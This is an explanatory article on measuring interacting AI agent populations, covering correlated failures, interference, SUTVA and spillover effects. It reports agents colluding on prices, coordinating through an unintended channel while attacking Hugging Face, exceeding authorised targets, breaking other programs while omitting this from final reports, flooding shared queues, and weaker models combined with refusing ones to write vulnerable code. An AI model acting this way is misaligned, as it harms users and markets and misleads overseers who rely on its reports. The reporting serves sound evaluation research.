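# Measuring the behaviour of interacting AI agent populations

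## Why scores for single agents assume independence

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps. The model reads an instruction, calls tools such as a browser or a code interpreter, checks the results and chooses the next action. An evaluation usually gives one agent a batch of tasks and reports the share of attempts that succeeded. Companies also run agents in large numbers, which may write to one another, wait for the same computers and run on the same underlying model. Measuring the behaviour of such populations is a newer subject than testing one agent. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) describes early research on models in isolation or in conversation with people, and a more recent turn to groups of agents.

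The statistics of interacting populations predate AI agents. Epidemiologists have long known that vaccinating one person also protects the people nearby. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (Bhadra and Schweinberger, 2025) uses the example of a teenager who sees an advertisement for designer clothes and passes it on to a friend who never saw it. Evaluators of agent populations can borrow much from this work. The ordinary benchmark score is the easiest place to see why ordinary methods fall short, because its error bar is meaningful only under certain conditions.

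### How trials become a rate with an error bar

Suppose an agent attempts n tasks and each attempt scores 1 for success or 0 for failure. The success rate is the average score, s̄. A fresh batch of n similar tasks would give a slightly different average, and the standard error (SE) estimates how widely such averages scatter:

SE = √( s̄(1 − s̄) / n )

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) describes a fictional model that answers 65.5% of 5,000 mathematics questions correctly. The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 64.2% to 66.8%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using this method with fewer than a few hundred data points.

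The formula also requires the trials to be independent and identically distributed (iid), meaning that every result comes from the same distribution and knowing one result doesn't help predict another. Because the distribution is the same, the average estimates a single underlying success rate. Independence justifies dividing by n. The variance of an average is the sum of the n individual variances and the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs of scores, divided by n². When the trials are independent, every covariance is zero and the variance shrinks as 1/n. If scores rise and fall together, the covariances are positive and far outnumber the variances, so an error bar that leaves them out is too short.

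This happens even in plain question-and-answer tests. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error grew from 0.44 to 1.34 once he allowed for correlation among questions about the same passage. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in many languages, it nearly doubled. Repeated attempts at one question are also correlated, so the Python library *evalci* (2026) can compute confidence intervals by resampling whole groups of attempts.

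Some scores depend more on independence than an average does. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, reports pass^k, the probability that k independent and identically distributed trials all succeed. If each trial has a 90% chance of success, eight independent trials all succeed about 43% of the time, but this would rise to 90% if the trials always had the same outcome. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, point out that an evaluator can still apply the formula when one trial changes the next, but the result no longer has its stated meaning.

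### From one agent to a thousand

Even for one model, a score can estimate more than one quantity. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the larger set of similar questions. The second needs a wider uncertainty interval because the benchmark's questions are only a sample. Neither interval accounts for the further step in deployment from the behaviour of one agent to the behaviour of many at once.

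The example from here on is an invented population of 1,000 agents, each working for a different user. They exchange messages and send computing jobs to one shared queue. The evaluator measures two outcomes for each agent, the number of jobs it completes in a day and whether it repeats a particular false claim, scored 1 or 0. Receiving the claim is different from repeating it. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) has a usable rule, which counts an agent as "infected" only if it asserts, uses or retransmits the claim as true. The treatment, meaning the change whose effect the evaluator wants to know, is a new model version that some agents get while others stay on the old one.

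Suppose a one-agent benchmark puts the chance of repeating the false claim at 2%. If the 1,000 agents behave independently, about 20 of them will repeat it, with a standard deviation of 4.4, so the count will nearly always fall between 10 and 30. If they all respond alike, there is a 98% chance that none of them repeats the claim and a 2% chance that all of them do. The average is still 20, but the standard deviation is 140.

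The benchmark cannot distinguish these two populations because it estimates only the 2%, and more trials would not change that. *Validity*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, makes the general point that larger item pools and tighter intervals improve the estimate of performance on the benchmark's own distribution but do not show whether that performance carries over to anything else.

### Where dependence comes from

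Agents can fail together without communicating. Suppose the old model reads an invoice's due date of 03/04 as 3 April when the sender meant 4 March. Every agent using that model will pay such an invoice late. This is correlated failure, which occurs when agents share a weakness because they share a model, a prompt or an environment. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this shared weakness monoculture and traces it to the system's specification. It distinguishes monoculture from conformity, which arises while agents interact.

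Using several models reduces the problem of correlated errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even independent models would agree more often than that, but the paper also found that agreement rose with the models' accuracy and was higher between models from the same company.

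Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, work out what such correlation does to a crowd. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, separately, and removed from each model's trades the part that responded to the gap between price and true value. If what remains has variance σ² and average correlation ρ between agents, the variance of the average over N agents is

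(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks to zero as N grows, but the second does not change. In their data σ² was 0.021 and the floor, ρσ², was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such agents would cancel only about half of the variance. They also report that more capable pairs of models were more strongly correlated. But seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so that trend deserves more caution than its p-value of 0.001 suggests.

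Messages create another kind of dependence. For example, an agent might read a forged notice that a supplier has gone bankrupt and pass it to a second agent, which cancels an order. The second agent would have acted differently if the first had not passed on the notice. This is called interference, which means that one unit's treatment or behaviour changes another unit's outcome.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested whether conversation changes agents even on matters they never discussed. They ran groups of eight copies of one model, gave each copy a private brief about how to divide a budget, and let the copies talk in pairs for 30 rounds. Every copy filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after. In each of two scenarios, the answers of copies that talked shifted about 0.18 of a point per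 trait more than those of copies that had the same briefs but no conversation. A further control weakens this result somewhat, because copies that wrote alone, with the same number of model calls, showed roughly three-quarters of the extra shift, and chance could explain the remaining gap. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an interacting group counts as one observation, not eight. That seems right, but it follows more from the history the eight agents share than from the size of the shift.

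Agents that never communicate can still interfere with one another through a shared resource. In the example population, an agent that floods the queue with jobs makes all the others wait. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) describes a case at Netflix, where engineers tested a cap on video bitrate that they knew reduced congestion at scale. They capped a random part of the traffic and compared it with the rest, and the cap appeared to do nothing. Capped and uncapped traffic had passed through the same links and queues, so any reduction in congestion benefited both groups and did not show up in the comparison. *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem for customers waiting in any service system.

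Correlated failure and interference need different remedies. Adding a second model supplier won't relieve a crowded queue, for example, and agents can still misread a date when messages between them are blocked. Outcomes alone often don't show which problem occurred. Bhadra and Schweinberger explain that when an observer sees two related outcomes at a single moment, either may have influenced the other, or an unobserved factor may have driven both. If 40 agents repeat the false claim on the same afternoon, they may have received it from each other, or they may share a model that is prone to accepting it.

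### Potential outcomes and SUTVA

Statisticians use potential outcomes to state exactly which assumption interference violates. *Challenges in Statistics* (Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, 2025) traces the notation to Jerzy Neyman's work on randomised experiments in the 1920s and Donald Rubin's 1974 extension of it. Write z_i = 1 if agent i gets the new model version and z_i = 0 if it stays on the old one. The agent has two potential outcomes, Y_i(1), the number of jobs it would complete on the new version, and Y_i(0), the number it would complete on the old. The effect of the upgrade on that agent is Y_i(1) − Y_i(0). An agent runs only one version on a given day, so nobody can observe both outcomes. Experimenters therefore assign versions at random and compare the average number of jobs completed in each group.

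Writing Y_i(0) for the number of jobs agent i completes on the old version assumes that this number doesn't depend on which versions the other 999 agents run. Suppose the queue clears 10,000 jobs a day and shares its capacity in proportion to how fast agents submit work, and the new version submits twice as fast as the old. If every agent runs the old version, each completes 10 jobs a day. If a random half of the agents are upgraded, those still on the old version complete 6.7 and the upgraded ones complete 13.3. If every agent except i is upgraded, agent i completes 5. Y_i(0) can therefore be 10, 6.7 or 5, depending on which versions the other agents run.

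A randomised comparison made when half the agents have the new version would suggest that it doubles output. Once every agent has it, each completes 10 jobs, as before.

When agents can affect one another, agent i's outcome must be written as a function of every agent's treatment, Y_i(z_1, ..., z_N). The stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA) lets an evaluator shorten this to Y_i(z_i). *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) credits the assumption to David Cox in 1958 and Rubin in 1980. Agents' failures can be correlated without violating SUTVA. For example, all 1,000 agents can misread the same date while each one's outcome still depends only on its own model version. An error bar that assumes independence is then wrong, but the effect remains well defined. If agents interfere with one another through messages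 or the queue, they violate SUTVA, and the effect itself must be redefined.

SUTVA has a second part, which evaluators of hosted models can easily violate. *Hard, harder, hardest*, an article on medical trials, lists it as consistency: the observed outcome is the potential outcome for the treatment the unit actually received. This requires "the new version" to be one definite thing. Zheng and colleagues repeated their experiment on other models, including one from DeepSeek. For that model, the runs with and without conversation were requested under different model names, with no record of the exact revisions, so an effect of conversation would be indistinguishable from an effect of a changed model.

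An analyst who drops SUTVA has to assume some other structure in its place, using judgement about how far interference reaches. With two possible treatments and N agents, there are 2^N possible assignments, which for 1,000 agents is a 302-digit number. Each agent has a potential outcome for every assignment, and a run of the population reveals only one of them. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) considers the extreme case in which every assignment exposes every agent to something unique, and concludes that an experiment would then offer no meaningful way to estimate the average effect of any particular exposure. No two observations would be of the same condition.

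### Describing who can affect whom

Most such assumptions refer to a network. Each agent is a node, and an edge joins two agents if one can affect the other, for instance by sending it a message. Edges may have a direction, since an agent that broadcasts to hundreds may read messages from only a few. The degree of a node is its number of edges, and the agents at the other ends are its neighbours. A cluster is a set of nodes with many edges among themselves and few to other nodes, such as the agents of people who work in one office. Statisticians also use "cluster" for any group of related observations, like Miller's questions about a single passage. An agent's network position is its degree, its cluster and its distance from other agents.

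How far the false claim spreads can depend heavily on the position of the agent it starts with. In simulations with agents built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found that invented information spread faster and reached a larger share of the network when it started with a central agent. When it started at the edge, it often went no further. Testing an agent by itself can't account for the position it will have in a network.

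The number of potential outcomes is manageable if only an agent's own version and those of its neighbours in a network affect it. An agent with four neighbours then has 2^5 = 32 potential outcomes, however large the population. If only the number of neighbours with the new version matters, the agent has 10. Such a rule is called an exposure mapping, and it can be wrong. In the experiments of *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), an agent that hears a false claim from a neighbour can republish it as an article, which agents far outside that neighbourhood later find by web search. For jobs completed, the message network is the wrong network, because the shared queue connects every pair of agents and so gives each one 999 neighbours.

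## Which risks a one-agent benchmark misses

A one-agent benchmark estimates how one agent's results are distributed across the situations it contains. With enough independent trials, an evaluator can learn that an agent fails 1% of the time, or that it usually finishes in nine minutes but occasionally takes two hours. Applying those figures to a deployed population assumes that the agents fail independently and that the situations they meet resemble the benchmark's, even though other agents now help create those situations. Correlated failures violate the first assumption, and interference between agents violates the second. A population also produces results that a single agent can't, such as a market price or a consensus, so a one-agent benchmark can't estimate them.

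### Failures that arrive together

Take 100 agents that each fail 1% of the time. As with the false claim, dependence between the agents leaves the expected number of failures at 1 but changes the spread around it. If the outcomes of any two agents have correlation ρ, the number of failures among N agents with failure rate p has variance

N p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If the agents are independent, ρ is zero and the standard deviation is about 1.0. A correlation of only 0.1 multiplies the variance by 10.9, which raises the standard deviation to 3.3. If the agents always succeed or fail together, the standard deviation reaches 9.9.

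The correlation doesn't determine the whole distribution of failures, but a standard model, the beta-binomial, can supply the rest. In this model, each run draws a failure rate from a beta distribution, and the agents then fail independently at that rate. With an average rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.1, about 79% of runs have no failures, compared with 37% for independent agents. About 3% of runs have ten or more failures, which would happen less than once in ten million runs if the agents were independent. An evaluator who ran this population three times would see no failures about half the time, so a few runs without failures are weak evidence that failures don't cluster.

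Clustering matters only if failures do more harm when they coincide. Ten late invoices spread over a year do about as much harm as ten in one afternoon. But ten trading agents that sell the same asset at once can move its price, and if ten backups fail on the same night, there may be nothing to restore from.

Correlations between current models' errors can be much higher than 0.1, at least when the models answer the same questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The figure was 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers might have leaked into training data. The paper gives a usual range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is loose. Surprising events also cause errors by every forecaster, human or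 AI, so some correlation would remain even if the models had nothing in common.

A popular way to reduce errors is to ask several models and take the majority answer, which works well if their mistakes are independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tried this with 15 models. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

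Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several groups of agents that made similar choices on open-ended work, which leaves more room to differ than multiple-choice questions do. In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same moment. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, under any name, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

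The name "mvp-game-loop" is fine if one agent chooses it, but it is a problem when 18 of 30 agents choose it in a repository where names must be unique. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. The result is therefore better evidence about copies that start from nearly the same context than about a mixed population.

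### Conditions that other agents create

When agents influence one another, the benchmark's average is wrong too. Suppose each agent in the example population of 1,000 repeats the false claim 30% of the time after hearing it from a colleague and 2% of the time otherwise. A benchmark that tests agents in isolation would measure 2%. If a tenth of the deployed agents have heard the claim from a colleague, the true rate is 4.8% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%).

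The evaluator could measure the 30% by planting a colleague's message in the benchmark. The share of agents that will receive such a message is harder to estimate, because it depends on what the other agents do and grows as more of them repeat the claim. The evaluator would need to run the population or have a good model of it.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly, each time in a different style and starting from the previous version. After every rewrite, GPT-3.5 answered ten factual questions about the original article. Its answers were right about 96% of the time at first and less than 60% of the time by the eighth rewrite. If every rewrite lost the same proportion, the loss was about 6% each time, which might well seem acceptable in a test of a single rewrite. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the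 size of the loss doesn't carry over to current models, but small losses would compound in the same way for any model that makes them.

Other agents can also make an agent more accurate. In experiments summarised in the undated slides *Cooperative AI seminar*, belief in planted misinformation often stayed low when every agent could reach every other or all connected through one hub. Honest agents in these networks had short paths to one another and could cross-check what they heard. A benchmark's average can therefore be too high or too low for the population, so an evaluator can't correct it with a standard safety margin.

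Agents that share resources can affect each other without exchanging messages. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. An agent with the system to itself would lose little by polling that often, and a one-agent benchmark might even score it higher for speed. The agents' similarity made the harm worse, because a queue can handle one agent polling this often more easily than a group doing the same.

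The two numbers don't measure how much work the flood prevented. Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have accepted from better-behaved agents, and it reports these figures for only one run. For the example population, the evaluator would want the jobs completed per day as a share of the queue's capacity of 10,000.

### Results that only a group has

One-agent trials cannot measure a deadlock or a cartel, because each involves more than one agent. A group may also fail when each agent does its own part correctly. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without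 this training.

Price collusion needs at least two sellers. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which competing sellers set prices for the same product. All the agents had the same wholesale cost, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

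Anthropic counts both results as collusion. The agreement on minimum prices plainly is. In the textbook version of this game, however, sellers with equal costs compete until they all charge a price equal to their cost, so price matching points to collusion only if the common price stays well above cost. Anthropic doesn't report where the price settled. Assad and colleagues (2020), whose work Hammond and colleagues summarise, used a more telling measure, sellers' margins over wholesale prices. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, these margins rose by 28% in markets with two sellers and by 9% across all markets with any competition.

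Outcome measures like these can also reveal collusion that a judge reading the agents' messages might miss. In the experiments in *Cooperative AI seminar*, agents began to collude without being prompted once they had a secret channel. The researchers checked language-model judges against regret, a score of how far a result falls short of the best one available. Some of the judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, couldn't reliably identify the collusion.

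Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment measures how well a group pools its knowledge. The facts all members share favour the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members would reverse the choice. Groups of four agents discussed decisions such as whom to hire and then voted between two options, in 400 episodes per model. A majority chose the right option about 85% of the time in groups of Mythos 5 agents, and between 17% and 36% of the time in groups of the other models. Four agents voting at random would do so 31% of the time, because a two–two tie isn't a majority.

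A single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%. The models could evidently weigh the evidence once they had it, so the group's lower score came from dividing the facts among four agents. Some agents may have kept a decisive fact to themselves, or others may have heard it and voted with the apparent consensus anyway. Counting how often agents mentioned each decisive fact would distinguish between these explanations.

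In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents assignments that could not all succeed. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same server program in a different programming language, and none knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and sorted the endings into four groups:

- force, in which one agent imposed its result
- passivity, in which all but one agent withdrew
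- truce, in which all three agreed on a resolution
- no settlement

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. None of these agents would have had another agent to fight if it had been given the same job alone.

An episode's final label can leave out much of what happened. Some conflicts between Mythos agents first ended by force, and the agents reached a truce only after undoing the forced outcome. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a performance contest, and the losers abandoned the language their users had asked for. Such an episode counts as a truce for the group but a failure for two of the three users, so an evaluator should record both outcomes.

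A group score can also look good because the agents avoid one another. Anthropic had groups of agents build a web game over 12 hours and measured what share of their proposed code changes they merged into the main version. All the groups produced bad games, but their merge rates differed. In groups of 80, agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes and merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a substantial amount of shared code. On merge rate alone, agents that kept apart would have scored as well as agents that worked together.

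In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argued in August 2026 that many safety properties don't compose, meaning that a group can lack them even when every member has them. He cites Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who show that individually corrigible agents, which accept correction, can be incorrigible as a group. Dangerous capabilities can also appear when models are combined. Jones and colleagues (2024), whose experiment Hammond and colleagues describe, combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that has fewer restrictions. Each model alone succeeded in generating vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, while the combination succeeded 43% of the time. An evaluator who tested the two models separately could have passed both.

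One such counterexample is enough to show that a group of safe agents isn't always safe, but there is less evidence on how often this happens in practice. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that its agents had coordinated through an unintended channel while attacking the AI company Hugging Face. Anderson thinks the group made its members' misconduct worse, since some agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. But he notes that an agent was unlikely to find the channel unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents in contact with the group may therefore have been the worst behaved to begin with.

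### Matching risks to measurements

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways in which groups of agents fail. Agents with the same goal can miscoordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents that people want to compete can collude. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures, and they acknowledge that the categories overlap. The categories describe causes rather than errors of measurement, so the table sorts them by the reason a one-agent benchmark would miss them. Network effects take two rows because an error that spreads through a network changes the average, while a weakness that agents share does not always change it.

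| Risk | Why a one-agent benchmark misses it | Measurement that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Only a group has the outcome | Success on joint tasks by agents that pass alone |
| Conflict | Only a group has the outcome | How disputes end, and what each user gets compared with the best feasible settlement |
| Collusion | Only a group has the outcome | Price margin above the competitive level |
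| Information asymmetries (some agents know what others don't) | Other agents decide what each one learns, which changes the average | Group accuracy compared with one agent that has every fact |
| Network effects: spreading errors | Agents work from one another's output, which changes the average | Accuracy after each handover |
| Network effects: shared weaknesses | The average may be right, but failures cluster | How often pairs of agents fail together |
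| Selection pressures (people or processes keep and copy successful agents) | The mix of agents changes, and the average with it | Behaviour over successive generations |
| Destabilising dynamics (agents react to one another's reactions) | Feedback changes the average and creates group outcomes such as crashes | Size of swings and time to recover |
| Commitment and trust | An agent's choice depends on whether it can rely on others, which changes the average | Deals completed with and without binding promises |
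| Emergent agency (a group acquires abilities or goals that no member has) | Only a group has the outcome | Group success on tasks that every member fails alone |
| Multi-agent security | Attacks spread between agents, or combine abilities that no single agent has | Share of agents compromised after an attack on one, and success of mixed teams |

The evidence for the risks in these rows is uneven. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of emergent agency quite speculative, and emergent agency is the only risk factor for which they offer no case study. There is evidence of collusion from real markets.

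Selection pressures and destabilising dynamics unfold over time, so a benchmark that starts every trial afresh can't capture them. In an experiment reported by Hammond and colleagues, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a repeated social dilemma and let later generations inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, while groups of GPT-4 agents began at around 70% and declined. An evaluator who stopped after the first generation would have seen a modest difference between the models and missed the decline.

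### What testing one agent still reveals

One-agent tests are still worth running because a population's behaviour depends partly on what each agent tends to do in a given situation, and testing agents one at a time is the easiest way to measure that. A one-agent test can also include someone else's work. *CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks that needed a resource that a running program was already using, such as disk space, a network port or a meeting room. It kept a case only if the task succeeded with the resource free, ran into trouble while the program held it, and succeeded again after the program released it. That left 268 cases covering 55 types of resource.

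In 44.5% of runs across 17 models, the agent completed its task but left the other program failing its health check. An ordinary benchmark would count those runs as successes. The rate ranged from 25.2% to 61.2% depending on the model and the software that ran it. Instructing the agent to avoid affecting existing work lowered the overall rate only to 38.2%. In 31.9% of audited takeovers, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it, so an evaluator who read only the final reports would miss those cases.

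Xie and colleagues present ClashBench as a stress test, not an estimate of how often such incidents happen. Every case contains a conflict by design, whereas deployed agents meet conflicts at a rate that depends on how many agents there are and what they choose to do. The 18 agents that picked the same branch name suggest that copies of a model may often collide over names. In ClashBench, name collisions also led to deliberate interference in 84.0% of runs, more than any other kind of conflict. The two findings come from different models and settings, so they shouldn't be multiplied together, but they suggest that a population test might look at name collisions first. ClashBench also doesn't show what happens after an agent interferes, because its running programs can't negotiate or retaliate as another agent could.

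One-agent tests can reveal some correlation as well. The evaluator has separate agents attempt the same items and counts how often two attempts at one item both fail. If the overall failure rate is p and both attempts fail in a share q of pairs, the correlation is

(q − p²) / (p(1 − p))

If each attempt fails 1% of the time, two independent attempts both fail in 1 pair out of 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 between their failures raises that to about 11 pairs. Detecting this difference takes a great many attempts, but the agents don't need to interact. Similarly, thirty separate runs from the starting point of Anthropic's game project would show whether agents favour "mvp-game-loop" when they can't see one another.

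Comparing models in this way can reveal links that aren't apparent from their names. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A buyer who chose both for diversity would have gained very little.

This estimate applies to agents that face the same item. Whether deployed agents fail together also depends on how often they encounter the same input at about the same time. Anderson worries about agents that share an environment, such as a company's entire code repository, where one misleading feature could affect them all. The estimate also excludes failures caused by messages between agents, because each test attempt runs in isolation.

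A population test sometimes adds less than it first appears to. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, about a third as many per token. But Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core code of each project, and about half of the flaws the group found were elsewhere. Within the core code, the two methods performed about equally well per token. Most of the apparent benefit of coordination came from the freedom to look in more places, which an evaluator could also have given the independent agents.

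### Multi-agent tests in system cards

Developers usually publish a new model's test results in a document called a system card. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that only two kinds of multi-agent test had appeared in these cards. One was a set of basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. The other was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run rival businesses.

Anderson's count was slightly low even then. Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a multi-agent score of 86.57% on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, compared with 83.73% for a single agent. The blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a search test in which Opus 4.5, a still older model, directed other Claude models. Anderson may not have counted tests in which one agent hands out work to others. Such tests measure whether delegation raises a score, and agents with a common task and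 a clear chain of command have little occasion to collude or fight.

This may have begun to change since August. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card released with those two Claude models in November, and one part of its discussion of alignment is headed "The Anti-Swarm". The heading suggests that the card now addresses swarms, though not necessarily by testing several agents together.

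OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack with a new test that scores one model at a time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in its public release, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. This test doesn't show how a model behaves in a group where other agents have already gone beyond their authorised targets. An evaluator could test part of this with a single agent by planting messages from misbehaving peers, but would need a real group to learn how often such messages arise.

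Anderson's count thus needs correcting, but his broader complaint appears to hold in December 2026, since published multi-agent tests remain rare and most measure capability. Commercial secrecy may be part of the reason. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents from different developers will meet in deployment, so their developers may have to test them together, which would give competitors a close look at their systems. They suggest that governments could help arrange such tests through their AI safety institutes.

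## Choosing the quantity to estimate

An evaluator who has decided to test the 1,000 agents together still has to decide what to measure. When agents share a queue, "the effect of the new version on jobs completed" can refer to several numbers, which don't always have the same sign.

Suppose the new version helps an agent finish more jobs but also resubmits any job that is slow to start, which clogs the queue for everyone else. The number of jobs an agent completes in a day is

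10 + 2 (if it has the new version) − 5 × (share of the other agents that have it)

If the evaluator upgrades a random half of the agents, the upgraded ones complete about 9.5 jobs each and the rest about 7.5, an effect of +2. If the operator then upgrades everyone, each agent completes 7 jobs instead of the original 10, an effect of −3. Both numbers are correct, but the +2 comes from comparing agents under the same congestion, while the −3 comes from comparing a congested population with an uncongested one.

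### Direct, spillover, total and overall effects

The biostatisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran separated these quantities in 2008, in a paper on vaccination. Suppose each agent gets the new version independently with probability p, so that about a share p of the population has it. Let μ(1, p) be the average outcome for an agent on the new version in that population, and μ(0, p) the average for an agent on the old one. The average over everyone is

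μ(p) = p μ(1, p) + (1 − p) μ(0, p)

In the example, μ(1, p) = 12 − 5p, μ(0, p) = 10 − 5p and μ(p) = 10 − 3p. Four effects follow, three of which compare a population at share p with one at share q:

- The direct effect is μ(1, p) − μ(0, p), which is 2.
- The spillover effect on agents that keep the old version is μ(0, p) − μ(0, q), which is −5(p − q).
- The total effect is μ(1, p) − μ(0, q), the sum of the direct and spillover effects, which is 2 − 5(p − q).
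- The overall effect is μ(p) − μ(q), which is −3(p − q).

When q is 0 and p is 1, the total and overall effects both equal −3. From here on, "total effect" means this comparison between treating everyone and treating no one. Bhadra and Schweinberger list it under two other names, the total treatment effect and the global average treatment effect. They warn that causal effects have no universal definitions once units interfere. An evaluator should therefore publish the formula along with the number.

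"Spillover" is especially ambiguous. The formula above describes the effect that an agent receives from the others. Bhadra and Schweinberger also define an indirect effect in the other direction, which is the effect of one agent's treatment on the outcomes of all the others. In the example, upgrading one more agent reduces the output of each of the other 999 agents by about 0.005 jobs a day, or about 5 jobs in total. The upgraded agent gains 2 jobs a day, so the upgrade changes the population's daily output by about −3 jobs. Park and Yang (2026), in *Decomposition of Spillover Effects Under Misspecification*, call this change the marginal policy effect. They credit Hu and colleagues with showing that it is exactly the sum of a direct and an indirect effect when treatments are assigned independently.

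The marginal effect equals the total effect here only because the formula is linear. If the queue kept up until 60% of agents had the new version and then collapsed, nobody could predict the collapse from a marginal effect measured at 20%. Direct effects can also depend on the share, so a reported direct effect is incomplete without the share at which it was measured. In the earlier example of a queue with a fixed capacity, the direct effect is 10/(1 + p). It falls from about 10 jobs when almost no agents have the new version to about 5 when almost all do, while the total effect is zero throughout.

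The effects serve different decisions:

| Decision | Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A user considers upgrading one agent | Direct effect at the current share | +2 |
| The operator considers upgrading every agent | Total effect | −3 |
| The operator considers going from 20% to 50% | Overall effect between those shares | −0.9 |
| The operator considers compensating users who keep the old version when half upgrade | Spillover effect on agents with the old version | −2.5 |

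Each user gains 2 jobs by upgrading, whatever the others do. If the choice is left to users, they would all upgrade, and each would end up with 7 jobs instead of 10. An evaluator who publishes only the direct effect would give each user sound advice but help bring about a result that none of them wants.

### What an exposure mapping assumes away

The example's formula relies on an exposure mapping, since it lets an agent's output depend only on its own version and on the share of other agents with the new version. An exposure mapping is a function f_i that assigns each possible pattern of treatment z to one of a few conditions for agent i. It is correctly specified if f_i(z) = f_i(z′) implies Y_i(z) = Y_i(z′), so that patterns assigned to the same condition give the agent the same outcome. Charles Manski called this constant treatment response in 2013, and Aronow and Samii built their general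 method for estimating effects on the same idea.

Four mappings are common. The counts below include the agent's own version.

| Exposure mapping | Conditions for one agent | What it assumes away |
|---|---|---|
| Own treatment only | 2 | All influence from other agents |
| Own treatment and whether any neighbour is treated | 4 | How many neighbours have the treatment, which ones, and everyone further away |
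| Own treatment and share of treated neighbours | 10, with four neighbours | Which neighbours have it, and everyone further away |
| Own treatment and share treated in the group | 100, in a group of 50 | Who in the group has it, and all other groups |

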